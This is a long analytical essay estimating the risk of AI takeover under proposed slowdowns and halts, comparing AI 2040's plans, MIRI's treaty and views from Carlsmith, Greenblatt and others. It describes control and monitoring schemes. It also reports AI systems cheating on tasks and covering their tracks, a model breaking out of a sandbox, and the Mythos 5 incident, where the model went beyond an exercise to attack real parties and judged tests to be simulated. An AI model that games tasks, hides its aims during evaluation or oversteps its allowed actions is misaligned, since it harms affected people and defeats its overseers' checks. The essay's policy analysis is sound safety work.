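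Plan A is so unlikely to be adopted that it accounts for only a small part of the good outcomes that the authors expect. Lifland gives it a 42% chance of leading to a great future, and his co-authors put the odds of its adoption at 3–15%. Together, these estimates imply a 1.3–6.3% chance that the world adopts Plan A and ends up with a great future. Lifland gives Plan D only a 10% chance of a great future, but his co-authors think it is so much more likely to happen that it contributes 2.5–5%. The comparison is rough because it combines different people's estimates, but it shows that someone can strongly prefer Plan A and still expect that a great future, if it comes, will quite possibly come from a race.

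All of these numbers may change. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the team asked him to stress that the plan is provisional, and that they will recommend going slower or faster if their calculations later favour it. They were still correcting the site and updating its supplements in September 2026. The plan's citizen's dividend, a payment to each person from AI profits, has already changed substantially. In Alexander's launch-day post, it starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. In the version Hamamoto read in October, it starts at $45,000 in 2032 and reaches about $1 million in 2035. The risk estimates are no more settled than the economic ones, so quotations of them should be dated.

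AI 2040 puts the deal with China before any serious regulation at home. Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had put domestic regulation first. He thinks China would take an American proposal more seriously if the United States had already made real sacrifices by restraining its own companies. Starting at home would also bring some of the benefits sooner, which matters because he gives even odds that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. Lifland's estimates assume that governments start in early 2029. If Kokotajlo is right about the timing, there is about a 50% chance that the intelligence explosion Plan A is meant to prevent will have begun by then, and an estimate of 28% would be too low for a plan that starts that late.

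## Why do some authors want a complete halt, and others no slowdown at all?

Lifland didn't put a number on the risk of Plan S, the indefinite halt, and the people who most want a halt don't either. They argue that every alternative is too dangerous, and they give only a verbal description of the risk that would remain after a halt.

### What a halt would forbid and how it would end

Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, compares four ways the world could respond to advanced AI. Under "Off Switch and Halt", governments build the legal and technical means to stop AI development everywhere, and later use them. Under the "US National Project", the US government races to build superintelligence and tries to control AI development worldwide. Under "Light-Touch", governments mostly leave companies alone, much as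 they do now. Under "Threat of Sabotage", countries restrain each other's AI development by threatening to attack rival projects. The table gives Barnett and Scher's ratings of the danger in each scenario.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
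| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher consider every scenario except the halt unacceptably risky. They attach no probabilities to their ratings, so the halt's "low" rating could mean 1% or 10%. That rating also applies to a halt that works, meaning one that continues until researchers have "justified confidence" that development can resume without catastrophic risk, perhaps after decades. This is the most demanding of the senses of success distinguished earlier, so the rating is closer to $r_h$, the risk if the agreement holds, than to $R$. However, they list "not a complete strategy" among the halt's drawbacks, and they rate the danger of a lasting bad regime no lower than under Light-Touch.

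The same team later drafted the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft bans any training run that uses more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Runs above $10^{22}$ operations need approval and monitoring. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must move them to monitored facilities. The draft also restricts research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, since better methods would otherwise undo the limits on chips.

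Under a complete halt, people could keep using existing AI and build narrow systems, for example for medical diagnosis. If Kokotajlo is right, the halt would be a smaller sacrifice than it sounds. He argues in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that even AI frozen at its present level would change society over 20 years as much as the internet did.

Scher and colleagues give no figure for the remaining risk either. They repeatedly cite 10%, a common expert estimate of the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction, and use it to argue that racing is unacceptable. They say a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with a race, but might not be enough. Because nobody knows how hard alignment is, they want a treaty that can last for decades but that leaders could end early if alignment turned out to be easier.

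The treaty has no end date. Its members would meet every three years to review it, and the United States and China could each veto fundamental changes. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions: an alignment field that has been solving problems for years, a consensus that its methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Barnett and Scher mostly leave what follows a halt to be decided later.

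A halt could also end badly. A country may withdraw on 12 months' notice, although MIRI explains that the other members could use those months to make sure it can't build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also foresee leaders who suspect a covert project and have to decide whether to abandon the treaty and build superintelligence themselves. They would have to decide quickly, possibly before anyone had solved alignment. An estimate of the risk under a halt would have to include this case, which is one reason to doubt that the overall figure would be as low as the table suggests.

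### Plan S or Plan A

The AI 2040 team has some sympathy for a halt. Its members' preferred version of Plan S would stop progress for at least three to five years, then resume it much more slowly than Plan A would. Lifland personally ranks this version well above Plans B, C and D but below Plan A.

Lifland's main reason is that the agreement may not last. He puts the chance that it dissolves or loses much of its force within five years at 35–40%, with wide error bars, and thinks each outcome accounts for about half of that risk. If a deal ended after three years, Plan S would have delayed the race but yielded much less safety research than Plan A. He also guesses that a halt would break down sooner, because better AI could help governments stabilise the deal, though he admits that AI progress could also destabilise it.

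Lifland thinks the main advantage of Plan S is that its first phase is simpler and harder to get wrong. A ban on new training requires few fine judgments, whereas a rising ceiling requires regulators to decide repeatedly whether the next step is safe. If the deal were very likely to last, he would consider the two plans close in value, with Plan S possibly better. He would still want superintelligence eventually, probably within 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and covert projects would remain dangerous in the meantime.

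A rough calculation shows how durable a halt would have to be. Suppose that a halt always leads to perfectly safe superintelligence if it lasts long enough, so that all of its risk comes from collapse. Suppose also that a collapse brings back the 75% risk of takeover that Lifland gives an unrestrained race. To do at least as well as his 28% for Plan A, the probability $h$ that the halt lasts long enough must satisfy

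$$75(1-h) \le 28, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h \ge 63\%.$$

Lifland's estimate for outright dissolution, about half of his 35–40%, is roughly 4% a year. At that rate, the chance that a halt is still in force drops below 63% after about 11 years. So on his numbers, a halt can match Plan A only if it achieves its purpose within about a decade, even on the generous assumption that everything goes well at the end.

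Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, whose staff spent months working on AI 2040, would rather go slower. He agrees with a description of his preference as a version of Plan S that tries to gain more than 25 years. In the calculation above, a 25-year halt is better than Plan A only if the chance of collapse is below about 2% a year, half of what Lifland's estimate implies.

Habryka also favours "Plan A*", and thinks that its limits on the chip supply alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The plan has an advantage if treaties are fragile, because a world with few chips can't return to a full-speed race on the day an agreement ends. Scher and colleagues consider going further and dismantling both the chips and the industry that makes them. They say a country that then broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. They chose a milder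 treaty, which keeps the chips under inspection, so that people could keep using today's AI.

The calculation changes a great deal for someone more pessimistic about alignment. If Plan A has a 70% risk of takeover and a race has a 95% risk, a halt is the better choice if it has more than about a 26% chance of lasting long enough. A 25-year halt would meet that threshold even with a 5% chance of collapse each year. So people who expect alignment under Plan A to fail anyway can support a halt without trusting treaties very much, because they lose little if it collapses.

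Nate Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, but Zvi quotes him as saying that attempting it "doesn't look completely fatal", because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. Soares and AI 2040 therefore disagree less than the plans' names suggest. Both accept that the world might begin with Plan A and later stop altogether, but they disagree about whether people would recognise when to stop.

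Pessimism about alignment also makes a halt harder to plan, because someone must still solve alignment before the halt ends. Scher and colleagues concede that AI systems might be able to do the research if developers were far more cautious than they are now, but they consider this an irresponsible gamble, partly because AI good enough for the hardest research may be too dangerous to use. That leaves most of the work to people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares want to raise human intelligence first and then have the enhanced researchers work on alignment. Joe Carlsmith, who describes their proposal in a 2026 essay, expects this to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the enhancements and create people who have them, and those people would still think at the speed of biological brains. The people who least trust AI systems to do alignment research therefore need the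 treaty to last longest.

### Proceeding while significant risk remains

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, takes a position between the two camps. He thinks that if alignment is hard, humanity will probably need to slow AI development to survive. He also thinks a large coalition could enforce limits on compute for at least a few years, but he doubts it could do so for decades, largely because one government can't easily check whether another is secretly improving its algorithms. He argues that it can be right to go ahead while a significant risk of misalignment remains.

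Carlsmith argues that waiting is risky even when an agreement works perfectly. He assumes a 0.1% chance each year of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as an engineered pandemic or nuclear war. The average living person also has about a 0.75% chance of dying in any given year. If safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from misalignment by enough to compensate. He puts the necessary reduction between 0.1 percentage points a year, for someone who cares mainly about the whole future of humanity, and 1 percentage point, for someone who cares mainly about people alive now.

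Under this test, whether to wait depends on how fast the risk is falling. Suppose superintelligence built today would have a 20% chance of ending in takeover, and research had slowed so much that another year would lower this by only 0.05 percentage points. The test would favour going ahead despite the high risk. If the risk were 5% but still falling by a percentage point a year, it would favour waiting. This is why Carlsmith objects to advocates who demand something like a formal proof of safety before lifting restrictions.

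Carlsmith expects the first few years of a slowdown to pass the test easily, because the easiest research would come first. He is less sure about later decades. Nick Bostrom favours a shorter slowdown in a 2026 analysis that Carlsmith summarises. Considering only the interests of people alive today, Bostrom finds that even a perfectly run slowdown should usually last a few years at most once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe. This can hold even when the initial risk of death from superintelligence is 99%, if further delay lowers that risk too slowly. Carlsmith thinks Bostrom overestimates people's background risk of death, and that leaving out future generations is a serious moral mistake. Someone who gives future generations great weight will accept a much longer delay.

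These thresholds assume that the agreement can't collapse. If it has a 4% chance of collapsing each year, and a collapse would lead to a race with a 75% risk instead of a careful project with a 30% risk, then a year of waiting adds about 1.8 percentage points of risk (4% of the 45-point difference). That is 18 times the risk added by pandemics and nuclear war in Carlsmith's example. How long the agreement is likely to last therefore matters far more than these background dangers when choosing between a decade and several decades, unless the dangers grow sharply during the delay.

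How long an agreement lasts may depend on how dangerous its members think AI is. Carlsmith argues that the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to, than to a prisoner's dilemma. People often compare the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's example, a country that builds superintelligence alone faces a 50% chance of extinction. The chance is 60% if its rival builds it first, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to race therefore has good reason to race too, but if it expects restraint, racing would raise the chance of extinction by 40 percentage points.

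Whether the country would still be tempted to abandon restraint depends on how much it dislikes sharing power. Suppose that extinction is worth nothing and that mutual restraint leads to a world halfway in value between one led by the country and one led by its rival. Restraint is then the better choice if the country thinks a rival-led world would be worth at least about a ninth as much as a world it led itself. Most governments could probably meet that condition if they believed the extinction estimates. A government that thought the danger was imaginary would have much less reason to hold back, and Carlsmith acknowledges that a single such government could ruin the arrangement. Lifland's 35–40% is presumably an average over these cases. A treaty signed because leaders feared extinction should last longer than one signed mainly for commercial or diplomatic reasons.

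Carlsmith is also more worried than the AI 2040 team about how an international agreement would approve the next step. A national regulator can study a company's secrets without passing them to competitors, but an international body would include staff from rival countries. Each government would therefore expect its secrets to leak, and the leaks could help covert projects. Sharing everything openly, as AI 2040's Plan A requires, removes the need for secrecy, but the leading country would give up its advantage in algorithms. A pure halt postpones the problem, because nobody has to approve anything until the members want to start building again. By then they may have had no practice at judging one another's systems.

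Carlsmith's position makes sense for someone who thinks alignment is hard but a few years of work, much of it by AI, would help a lot. It also requires believing that restrictions can hold for those years but probably not for several decades. He gives no estimate of the risk that would remain.

### The case against slowing down

Many people oppose a slowdown because they don't expect superintelligence soon, or don't think it would be nearly as powerful as the plans assume. Zvi quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who finds AI 2040 so implausible that he doesn't know where to begin. Lee describes a "chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like him who don't. Others expect powerful AI but think alignment is easy and companies will solve it in the ordinary course of business.

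All of these critics think little risk would remain after a slowdown because they think the risk was low to begin with, so their argument doesn't depend on how long treaties last. Zvi thinks superintelligence probably is coming soon, but he agrees that anyone who doesn't should oppose Plan A. Scott Alexander makes much the same concession in Astral Codex Ten, where he says that if AI is only going to bring a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the plan hardly matters.

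But the estimated risk of AI takeover without a slowdown has to be very low to rule out a slowdown on safety grounds alone. With Carlsmith's figure of 0.1% a year for other catastrophes, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk. If the takeover risk is 1%, a plan that eliminated it would leave the total risk about the same. If it is 10%, a plan that halved it would remove five points and add one. Someone could still object to the lost economic growth, the controls on research or the years of life lost while waiting for better medicine. These are serious objections, and for a critic who cares mainly about people alive today they could outweigh a five-point reduction in risk, but they are not evidence that the risk is low.

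Other critics accept that the danger may be real but think a pause would fail. One commenter on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a pause is highly unlikely to win enough international support. In this view, governments would then either pause with too small a coalition or back down without pausing. The discussion also includes concerns that progress would be faster than ever after a temporary pause and that alignment researchers need larger models to study.

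The objection about international support is mostly about whether a real slowdown will happen, but it also affects the risk that would remain under one if governments mistake a weak coalition for a strong one. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an American-Chinese pause without global enforcement would last a couple of years before others did. Both pauses would be much too short for the alignment research they think is necessary, so they agree with the critics that a small coalition isn't enough. Unlike the critics, they expect the two governments to be able to bring in or restrain nearly everyone else.

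A slowdown that is likely to fail could still be worth attempting, because the attempt might allow a year or two of useful work. To reject it, a critic has to believe that failure would leave the world worse off than not trying. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, because democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian countries, a badly designed policy could provoke a backlash, and enforcing a pause could give too few people too much power. He still favours trying, partly because a government that assumes its rivals will never cooperate gives them a reason not to cooperate.

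## Would a decade of research make advanced AI safe?

Arguments for a slowdown assume that research during the extra years would make advanced AI much safer. AI 2040's Plan A leaves most of this research to AI systems. The remaining risk therefore depends on whether developers can make initially untrusted systems trustworthy enough to do the research, and on how much an enormous number of them would achieve.

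### How the plan turns time into safety

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith states the basic requirement that developers have enough time at each stage to make sure the AIs they build next won't destroy humanity. Plan A includes a long pause at expert level to give them this time.

That level is a compromise. Weaker systems would be easier to guard but couldn't do the hardest safety research, while much stronger ones might outwit their guards. In their draft plan for a leading company, Greenblatt and his co-author also doubt that smarter systems would speed up the research much, because people would have to hold them back until someone understood their work well enough to know it was right.

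Kokotajlo described the steps to 80,000 Hours. Developers start by assuming that their AIs may be untrustworthy and invest heavily in control, which means preventing a system from doing harm even if it has harmful goals. Several AIs from different companies monitor every system as it works. Other teams train AIs to get past these monitors, and whenever one succeeds, the developers strengthen the monitoring. Kokotajlo thinks this can work for human-level tasks, because a human expert can still say what the AI should have done.

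Scott Alexander adds some practical details in Astral Codex Ten. The data centres' network connections would be so slow that copying a system out would take decades, and guards would search people for USB drives. Researchers would also deliberately build some misaligned AIs, under strict isolation, to find out what such systems try to do. If an AI escaped anyway, people would be ready to bargain with it. Alexander doesn't think these measures would hold a superintelligence, but he thinks AIs at the level of top humans may be less dangerous than their successors, because they would be worse at scheming consistently and would have fewer options that their training never covered.

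With these defences in place, developers try to make the systems honest. They change the training, see how behaviour changes, and look for better ways to read a system's reasoning. Some of this work is just fixing faulty training tasks. Companies probably train on some coding exercises that nobody can solve as intended, so a system can earn its reward only by cheating. Kokotajlo says companies already look for these exercises and fix them, but that this is not their top priority while they are racing.

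With more time, developers could also choose safer designs, even if they are less efficient. Today's systems do much of their long reasoning in written text, which people can read. Kokotajlo imagines a design that reasons in a form nobody can read and is about five times as efficient. A company racing its competitors would find that design hard to reject, but companies held to the same limit could all agree not to use it.

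He is optimistic that a couple of years of this, with huge investment, would produce expert-level AIs with a strong aversion to lying, along with textbooks explaining how training produced it. But the AIs would still be neural networks, so nobody could prove that they would stay honest in untested situations, or that the AIs they designed would be honest too.

Developers would then run these AIs in very large numbers. Kokotajlo imagines a billion, thinking 100 times as fast as people. The AIs might invent a new kind of AI whose good behaviour someone can prove, or set up a chain of trust in which each generation designs a successor that is better aligned than itself. Greenblatt's standard for a handoff is similar in that the first AIs people defer to must be aligned, wise and competent enough to make the next ones more so.

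By 2040, people therefore need AIs that they can trust to work out how to align a superintelligence, but they don't need to know how to do it themselves. Alexander writes that the scenario moves to superintelligence soon after the handoff only to keep the story going. He thinks that if the trusted AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that long.

The steps depend on one another, but their failures have different consequences. If billions of honest AIs look for a provably safe design and don't find one, the pause can continue and people are no worse off. If the AIs only seem honest, their research could be subtly wrong and people might act on it. Kokotajlo says MIRI's researchers expect the plan to fail this way, with people approving misaligned systems before they have any honest ones. So most of the danger in this sequence comes before the AIs start their research,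 when people are deciding whether to trust them.

A long slowdown would also leave time to try emulating human brains. The draft plan for a leading company suggests, with very low confidence, that powerful AIs and a massive effort might produce a working emulation within three to five years. Emulated people could think at machine speed and check the research themselves, so nobody would have to trust an AI's judgement on questions that are hard to check. The draft calls this almost hopeless for a company with a lead of a few months, but a decade could be long enough if that guess about timing is roughly right.

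### A million researcher-years

Lifland estimates that Plan A would yield a million researcher-years of safety work, 5,000 times the 200 he expects in a race. How much the extra work would reduce the risk depends on how quickly its returns diminish.

A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, suggests a simple model in which each doubling of the total effort removes a fixed percentage of the risk. Getting from 200 researcher-years to a million takes about 12.3 doublings. Suppose that the risk starts at 75%, Lifland's figure for the race, and that each doubling removes 10% of whatever risk is left. The risk under Plan A is then

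$$75\% \times 0.9^{12.3} \approx 21\%.$$

If the first doubling still removes 10% of the risk but the next removes only 5%, the one after that 2.5%, and so on, the risk levels off at about 61%, however many researchers join. The table shows both cases for several amounts of research. The 10,000 researcher-years could be a thousand people working for ten years.

| Researcher-years of safety work | Doublings from 200 | Risk if every doubling removes 10% | Risk if each doubling does half as much as the last |
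|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 5.6 | 41% | 61% |
| 1 million | 12.3 | 21% | 61% |
| 10 billion | 25.6 | 5% | 61% |

Even in the steadier case, each extra researcher contributes less than the one before. The last doubling before a million takes 500,000 researcher-years to produce the same gain as the first doubling, which took 200.

The table includes 10 billion researcher-years because Alexander writes of putting "tens of billions of researcher-years" into alignment once the AIs are trustworthy, which is at least 10,000 times Lifland's figure. Alexander and Lifland are probably counting different things. A billion AIs thinking at 100 times human speed would do 100 billion years of thinking in one year, but many of them would duplicate one another's work or wait for experiments to finish. In the steadier case, raising the figure from a million to 10 billion lowers the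 risk from 21% to 5%, but it makes no difference if returns diminish sharply.

Lifland's own risk estimates imply fairly steady returns. For the risk to fall from 75% under Plan D to 28% under Plan A, each of the 12.3 doublings has to remove about 8% of the remaining risk. The research has to remove slightly more than that per doubling, because the 28% also includes takeovers that happen after the agreement collapses.

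The model's main weakness is that it treats every researcher-year as equal. Much of the research done by AIs is useful only after someone has decided that it is correct and worth building on. If a thousand human experts spent ten years checking a million researcher-years of AI work, each would have to review 100 researcher-years of work every year. They could do that for results a computer can verify, such as formal proofs, but not for arguments about what a mind smarter than any of them would do in a situation nobody has seen.

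### What people could do alone

Kokotajlo thinks a decade of purely human research probably wouldn't be enough, but he doesn't argue for this directly. In the interview, he gives reasons why a few months would be too short, and some of these apply to ten years better than others.

One reason is that delays add up. There may be several paradigm changes between today's AI and superintelligence, each with many training runs, and developers may sometimes have to start over with a different architecture. Another is that a safe design may need more compute, which would make training take longer. Both are good reasons to expect a delay of years, but a decade would cover much of it. Developers could lose a year to each of five restarts and still have half the time left.

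Kokotajlo's other reason, that failures can stay hidden, applies to a decade of research almost as much as to a few months. Engineers can usually improve a product quickly because its faults show up quickly, but ten years of tests won't expose an AI's hidden aims if none of the tests can detect them. Researchers would need a better test, such as a reliable way to read a system's thoughts, and nobody knows how long that would take to invent.

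The table gives his view some support. A thousand people working for ten years would lower the risk only to 41%, even with fairly steady returns. The thousand is an illustration, and a government that took the problem seriously could pay for many more. This result matters most for a complete halt, under which only people and existing AI systems could do the research.

Some problems may be hard to solve faster, however many AIs work on them. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the plan's authors addresses how to make AIs competent at philosophy, which they would need to be if people relied on them to help decide what an aligned AI should value. The author's answer is largely that many people would have access to roughly human-level AIs for many years and would, with luck, make progress. That is a reason to want more time, but it doesn't provide a method for solving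 the problem or a way to estimate how much time would be enough.

### Would research stall during a pause?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, doubts that a pause would produce much useful research. In an online exchange with Greenblatt, he put the chance that AI directly causes human extinction in the next 30 years at about 4% and said he was very sceptical that a one-year pause would meaningfully reduce it. He thinks safety research depends on constant feedback between developing a technology and using it in the real world, and that a pause would interrupt this feedback.

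Greenblatt replied that a well-timed two-year pause would cut the risk of misaligned takeover by about a half, or maybe a third. His proposed pause would address much of Barnett's objection. It would begin when AIs could automate all safety work, and it would halt only advances in general ability. Companies could still put their existing systems to new uses, and perhaps make them cheaper and faster. The pause would happen only if AI was about to go from matching human AI researchers to far surpassing people in less than about two and a half years, and nobody yet had a robust solution to alignment.

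He also argued that rapid progress would itself destroy the feedback that Barnett values. AI might go from the human level to far beyond it in less than a year, possibly in less than four months. People would then have to hand the most important work to AIs that had existed for only a few months, with little experience of such handoffs. Barnett's objection is strong if development would otherwise be gradual, because stopping would then deprive researchers of years of useful experience, but weak if development would otherwise be over in months.

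Greenblatt roughly estimated that researchers might have a few months with about 7% of the work going into safety if there were no pause, and two years with about 70% if there were one. That is ten times as long with ten times the share of effort, or 100 times as much safety work, which is about 6.6 doublings. To halve the risk, each doubling would have to remove about 10% of the remaining risk. To cut it by a third, each would have to remove about 6%. Lifland's figures imply about 8%. This isn't independent confirmation, since Greenblatt and Lifland wrote AI 2040 together. Both rely on the assumption that returns stay fairly steady over a range of effort that nobody has tried.

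Under the same assumption and Greenblatt's estimate of the risk, most of the benefit of a ten-year pause would come in the first two years. In the exchange, he put the risk of takeover at about 30%, so the two-year pause would bring it down to 15% or 20%. Continuing for eight more years with the same workforce would multiply the total effort by five, which is only 2.3 more doublings. The risk would fall from 15% to about 12%, or from 20% to about 17%.

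The later years reduce the risk much more if the workforce keeps growing. In AI 2040, governments limit economic growth to about one doubling a year. If the number of AI researchers grew at the same rate, the work done in ten years would be about 340 times the work done in the first two, and the risk would fall to about 6% in the optimistic case and 12% in the other. A decade is therefore much safer than two years only if the additional AI researchers make a difference, and they won't if everything they produce has to wait for the same few human experts.

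Greenblatt's estimate could be much too high and the pause would still be worthwhile by his own test. He considered someone who cares only about people alive now and thinks each year of delay is as bad as 0.5% of them dying. For that person, a year of delay is worthwhile if it removes a fortieth of the takeover risk, which is 0.75 percentage points if the risk is 30%, as Greenblatt estimates. This is close to Carlsmith's threshold of one point for a person with similar concerns. Two years would have to remove about a twentieth of the risk, and Greenblatt expects them to remove at least six times that.

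Barnett's objection is weaker against Plan A than against a complete halt, because under Plan A people would be using expert-level AI throughout the economy. But they would mostly be learning about human-level AI. After several years, they may have learned most of what they can from using AI at that level, and they would still have no experience with anything smarter.

### Can AI systems do the research?

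Plan A needs AIs that are good at safety research, but AIs may not become good at everything at once. In their draft plan, Greenblatt and his co-author consider what would happen if AIs turned out to be much worse at conceptual research, whose results are hard to check, than at the rest of AI development. By the time AIs could take over the safety work, they might be speeding up AI development enormously. Governments that wanted to pause when AIs matched the best experts would then have two awkward options. They could pause when AIs matched experts at programming, which would leave the hardest safety questions to people. Or they could wait until AIs matched experts at safety research too, but by then safeguards would have to contain systems far better than people at many other tasks.

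Developers could narrow the gap by training AIs specifically for safety work, as the draft recommends. This should be easiest where a computer can score the result. Training an AI to judge conceptual arguments is harder, because someone has to decide which arguments are good, and experts may disagree. Some of the improvement would also make the AI more capable in general. A company with a lead of a few months could do little of this training, so extra years should help here.

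More time would also let people learn how to delegate work to AI. In his exchange with Barnett, Greenblatt warned that handing over very open-ended tasks, which people can't check directly, might bring new difficulties. During a pause, developers could hand over such tasks a few at a time and compare the results with the work of human experts. They could start with questions that people had already answered, though success on those would be weaker evidence about unanswered ones.

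### Would the AI researchers be honest?

Kokotajlo's billion researchers have to be trying to help, and today's systems don't always try. He told 80,000 Hours that over the past year or two there had been many cases of an AI knowingly cheating on a task and perhaps covering its tracks. These cases show that developers haven't made even present systems reliably honest. They are weaker evidence about what a slowdown could achieve, because companies built these systems while racing and had little time to remove the causes. But the known cases are only the ones someone caught, and nobody knows how many others went unnoticed.

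Cheating would do little harm to Plan A if it only wasted effort. Losing 500,000 out of a million researcher-years removes one doubling, which in the table's steadier case would raise the risk only from 21% to about 23%. False results would do much more harm. If an AI reports that a sound method failed, people may abandon it, and if they can't tell which reports are false, they may have to distrust all of them.

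Control doesn't solve this problem, because guards who can stop an AI from escaping may not notice that it has stopped trying to do good work. Developers also can't yet fully prevent escapes. Kokotajlo mentions a test in which Anthropic's Mythos model, when told to do so, broke out of a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and contacted a researcher. The sandbox was presumably much weaker than Plan A's guarded data centres, and a few more years of engineering should make isolation stronger.

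How trustworthy AIs have to be depends on what people want from them. The draft plan ranks AIs from least to most trustworthy, starting with those that scheme; then those that chase a good score without deceiving anyone; those that want to do each task as people intended; those that would reliably accept correction; and those that would reliably pursue what people would want on reflection. Kokotajlo's AI researchers seem to need only to want to do tasks as intended. An AI trusted with decisions that people couldn't reverse would have to be near the top of the ranking. A pause could therefore produce useful AI researchers long before anyone had solved alignment, if people could tell them apart from schemers.

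Anthropic's work on training gives more reason for hope. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models then almost never misbehaved on a test in which they faced fictional dilemmas of their own. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. The improvements carried over to situations quite unlike the ones in training. Training would have to generalize in this way for Kokotajlo to be right that ordinary trial and error could produce honest AIs in a couple of years.

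A ten-year agreement could also change which problems people work on. A six-year project makes little sense to someone who expects superintelligence in three years, but it would be worth starting if governments had agreed to wait. There would also be time to train more people to check what the AIs produce, which Plan A would badly need. A student who entered the field in the first year could be an experienced researcher by the sixth. Kokotajlo thinks a robust solution probably exists, but he accepts that there may be none to find, even with a vast number of honest AIs looking.

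## Could regulators approve a dangerous system while the agreement holds?

Even if researchers learn to build safe systems, regulators could mistake a dangerous system for a safe one. Kokotajlo thinks a mistaken approval is the most likely way for Plan A to fail after adoption. He told 80,000 Hours that it could happen at any time but that the risk is highest early on, when regulators would still be learning the job and outside scientists would have had little time to study the systems.

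The low estimates of remaining risk can be right only if regulators are very reliable. We can use Greenblatt's 7% as $r_h$, the risk of takeover if the agreement holds. If regulators made ten major approvals during the slowdown and nothing else could lead to a takeover, each approval could carry only about a 0.7% chance of leading to one.

### How approval would work

Under Plan A, a developer submits a safety case to its own country's regulator. As the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term, a safety case covers only a particular training or deployment context, so a case for running a system inside a guarded data centre doesn't justify selling it to the public.

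A developer can argue that a system is unable to do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it has no harmful aims. The first argument is the easiest to check, and AISI published a template for it in 2024, using cyberattacks as the example. But by spring 2026 two models had each completed one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks. As systems improve, developers will have to rely more on the other two arguments.

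Regulators would also decide which capabilities are too dangerous to develop yet and which training methods to ban. To help them, companies would publish their code and experiments, while the trained models stayed inside the data centres. Anyone could buy computing time there and run tests on a half-trained model. Covert projects would benefit from the published methods, but the plan allows this much openness mainly because its authors worry more about poor regulation. If the research stayed secret, officials would have to get most of their advice from employees of the companies they regulate.

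AI 2040, from the AI Futures Project, includes a short branch in which regulators approve a dangerous system, and its main story has a dispute that could have ended the same way. In 2031, a Chinese company finds that it may be able to build AI that learns on the job from small amounts of data. This would be worth a great deal of money, but it would undermine the existing safety cases, which depend on studying a system before its release. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, while American regulators and independent assessors want a ban. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and bargain, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

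If the president had cared more about getting something else from Xi, China's approval might have stood. The company could then have released a system that passed every test and later learned things nobody had tested.

A second regulator helps most if it can block the first one's mistakes. Suppose two countries' regulators each miss 10% of dangerous systems. If their mistakes are independent and either can veto an approval, only 1% get past both. But if half of each regulator's mistakes come from a flaw in tests that both use, at least 5% get past both. Plan A also doesn't guarantee each country a veto. It expects countries to ban whatever a majority of them, weighted by bargaining power, considers unsafe.

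A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan objects that this is not a decision procedure, and that bargaining power gives little reason to expect wise decisions. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and thinks this loose arrangement is still a significant improvement on the status quo. That is a fair defence of adopting the plan, but the plan could be better than a race and still leave a large risk that regulators approve a dangerous system.

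### Trusting a system that hides its aims

A system that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from an accident in July 2026, when AISI was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards for general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI's security staff discovered this after noticing unusual data transfers out of its systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

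In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A regulator who only interviewed the model would have heard the right answer but learned little about what it would do. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but other companies' models gave similar results.

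AISI (2026) reported that newer Claude models in its investigation attacked less often but more often said they were being tested. According to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), an article on the technology news site XenoSpectrum, AISI and Anthropic disagree about why the newer models behaved better. Better training would make the models safer outside tests too, whereas merely recognising the test would not. Either would produce the same improvement in test results, so a regulator who saw only the results couldn't tell which was responsible.

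A rough calculation shows how much depends on the explanation. Suppose that 30% of the systems submitted for approval have dangerous hidden aims, and that the tests never reject a good system. If the tests catch 80% of the dangerous ones, the share of approved systems that are dangerous is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7} \approx 8\%.$$

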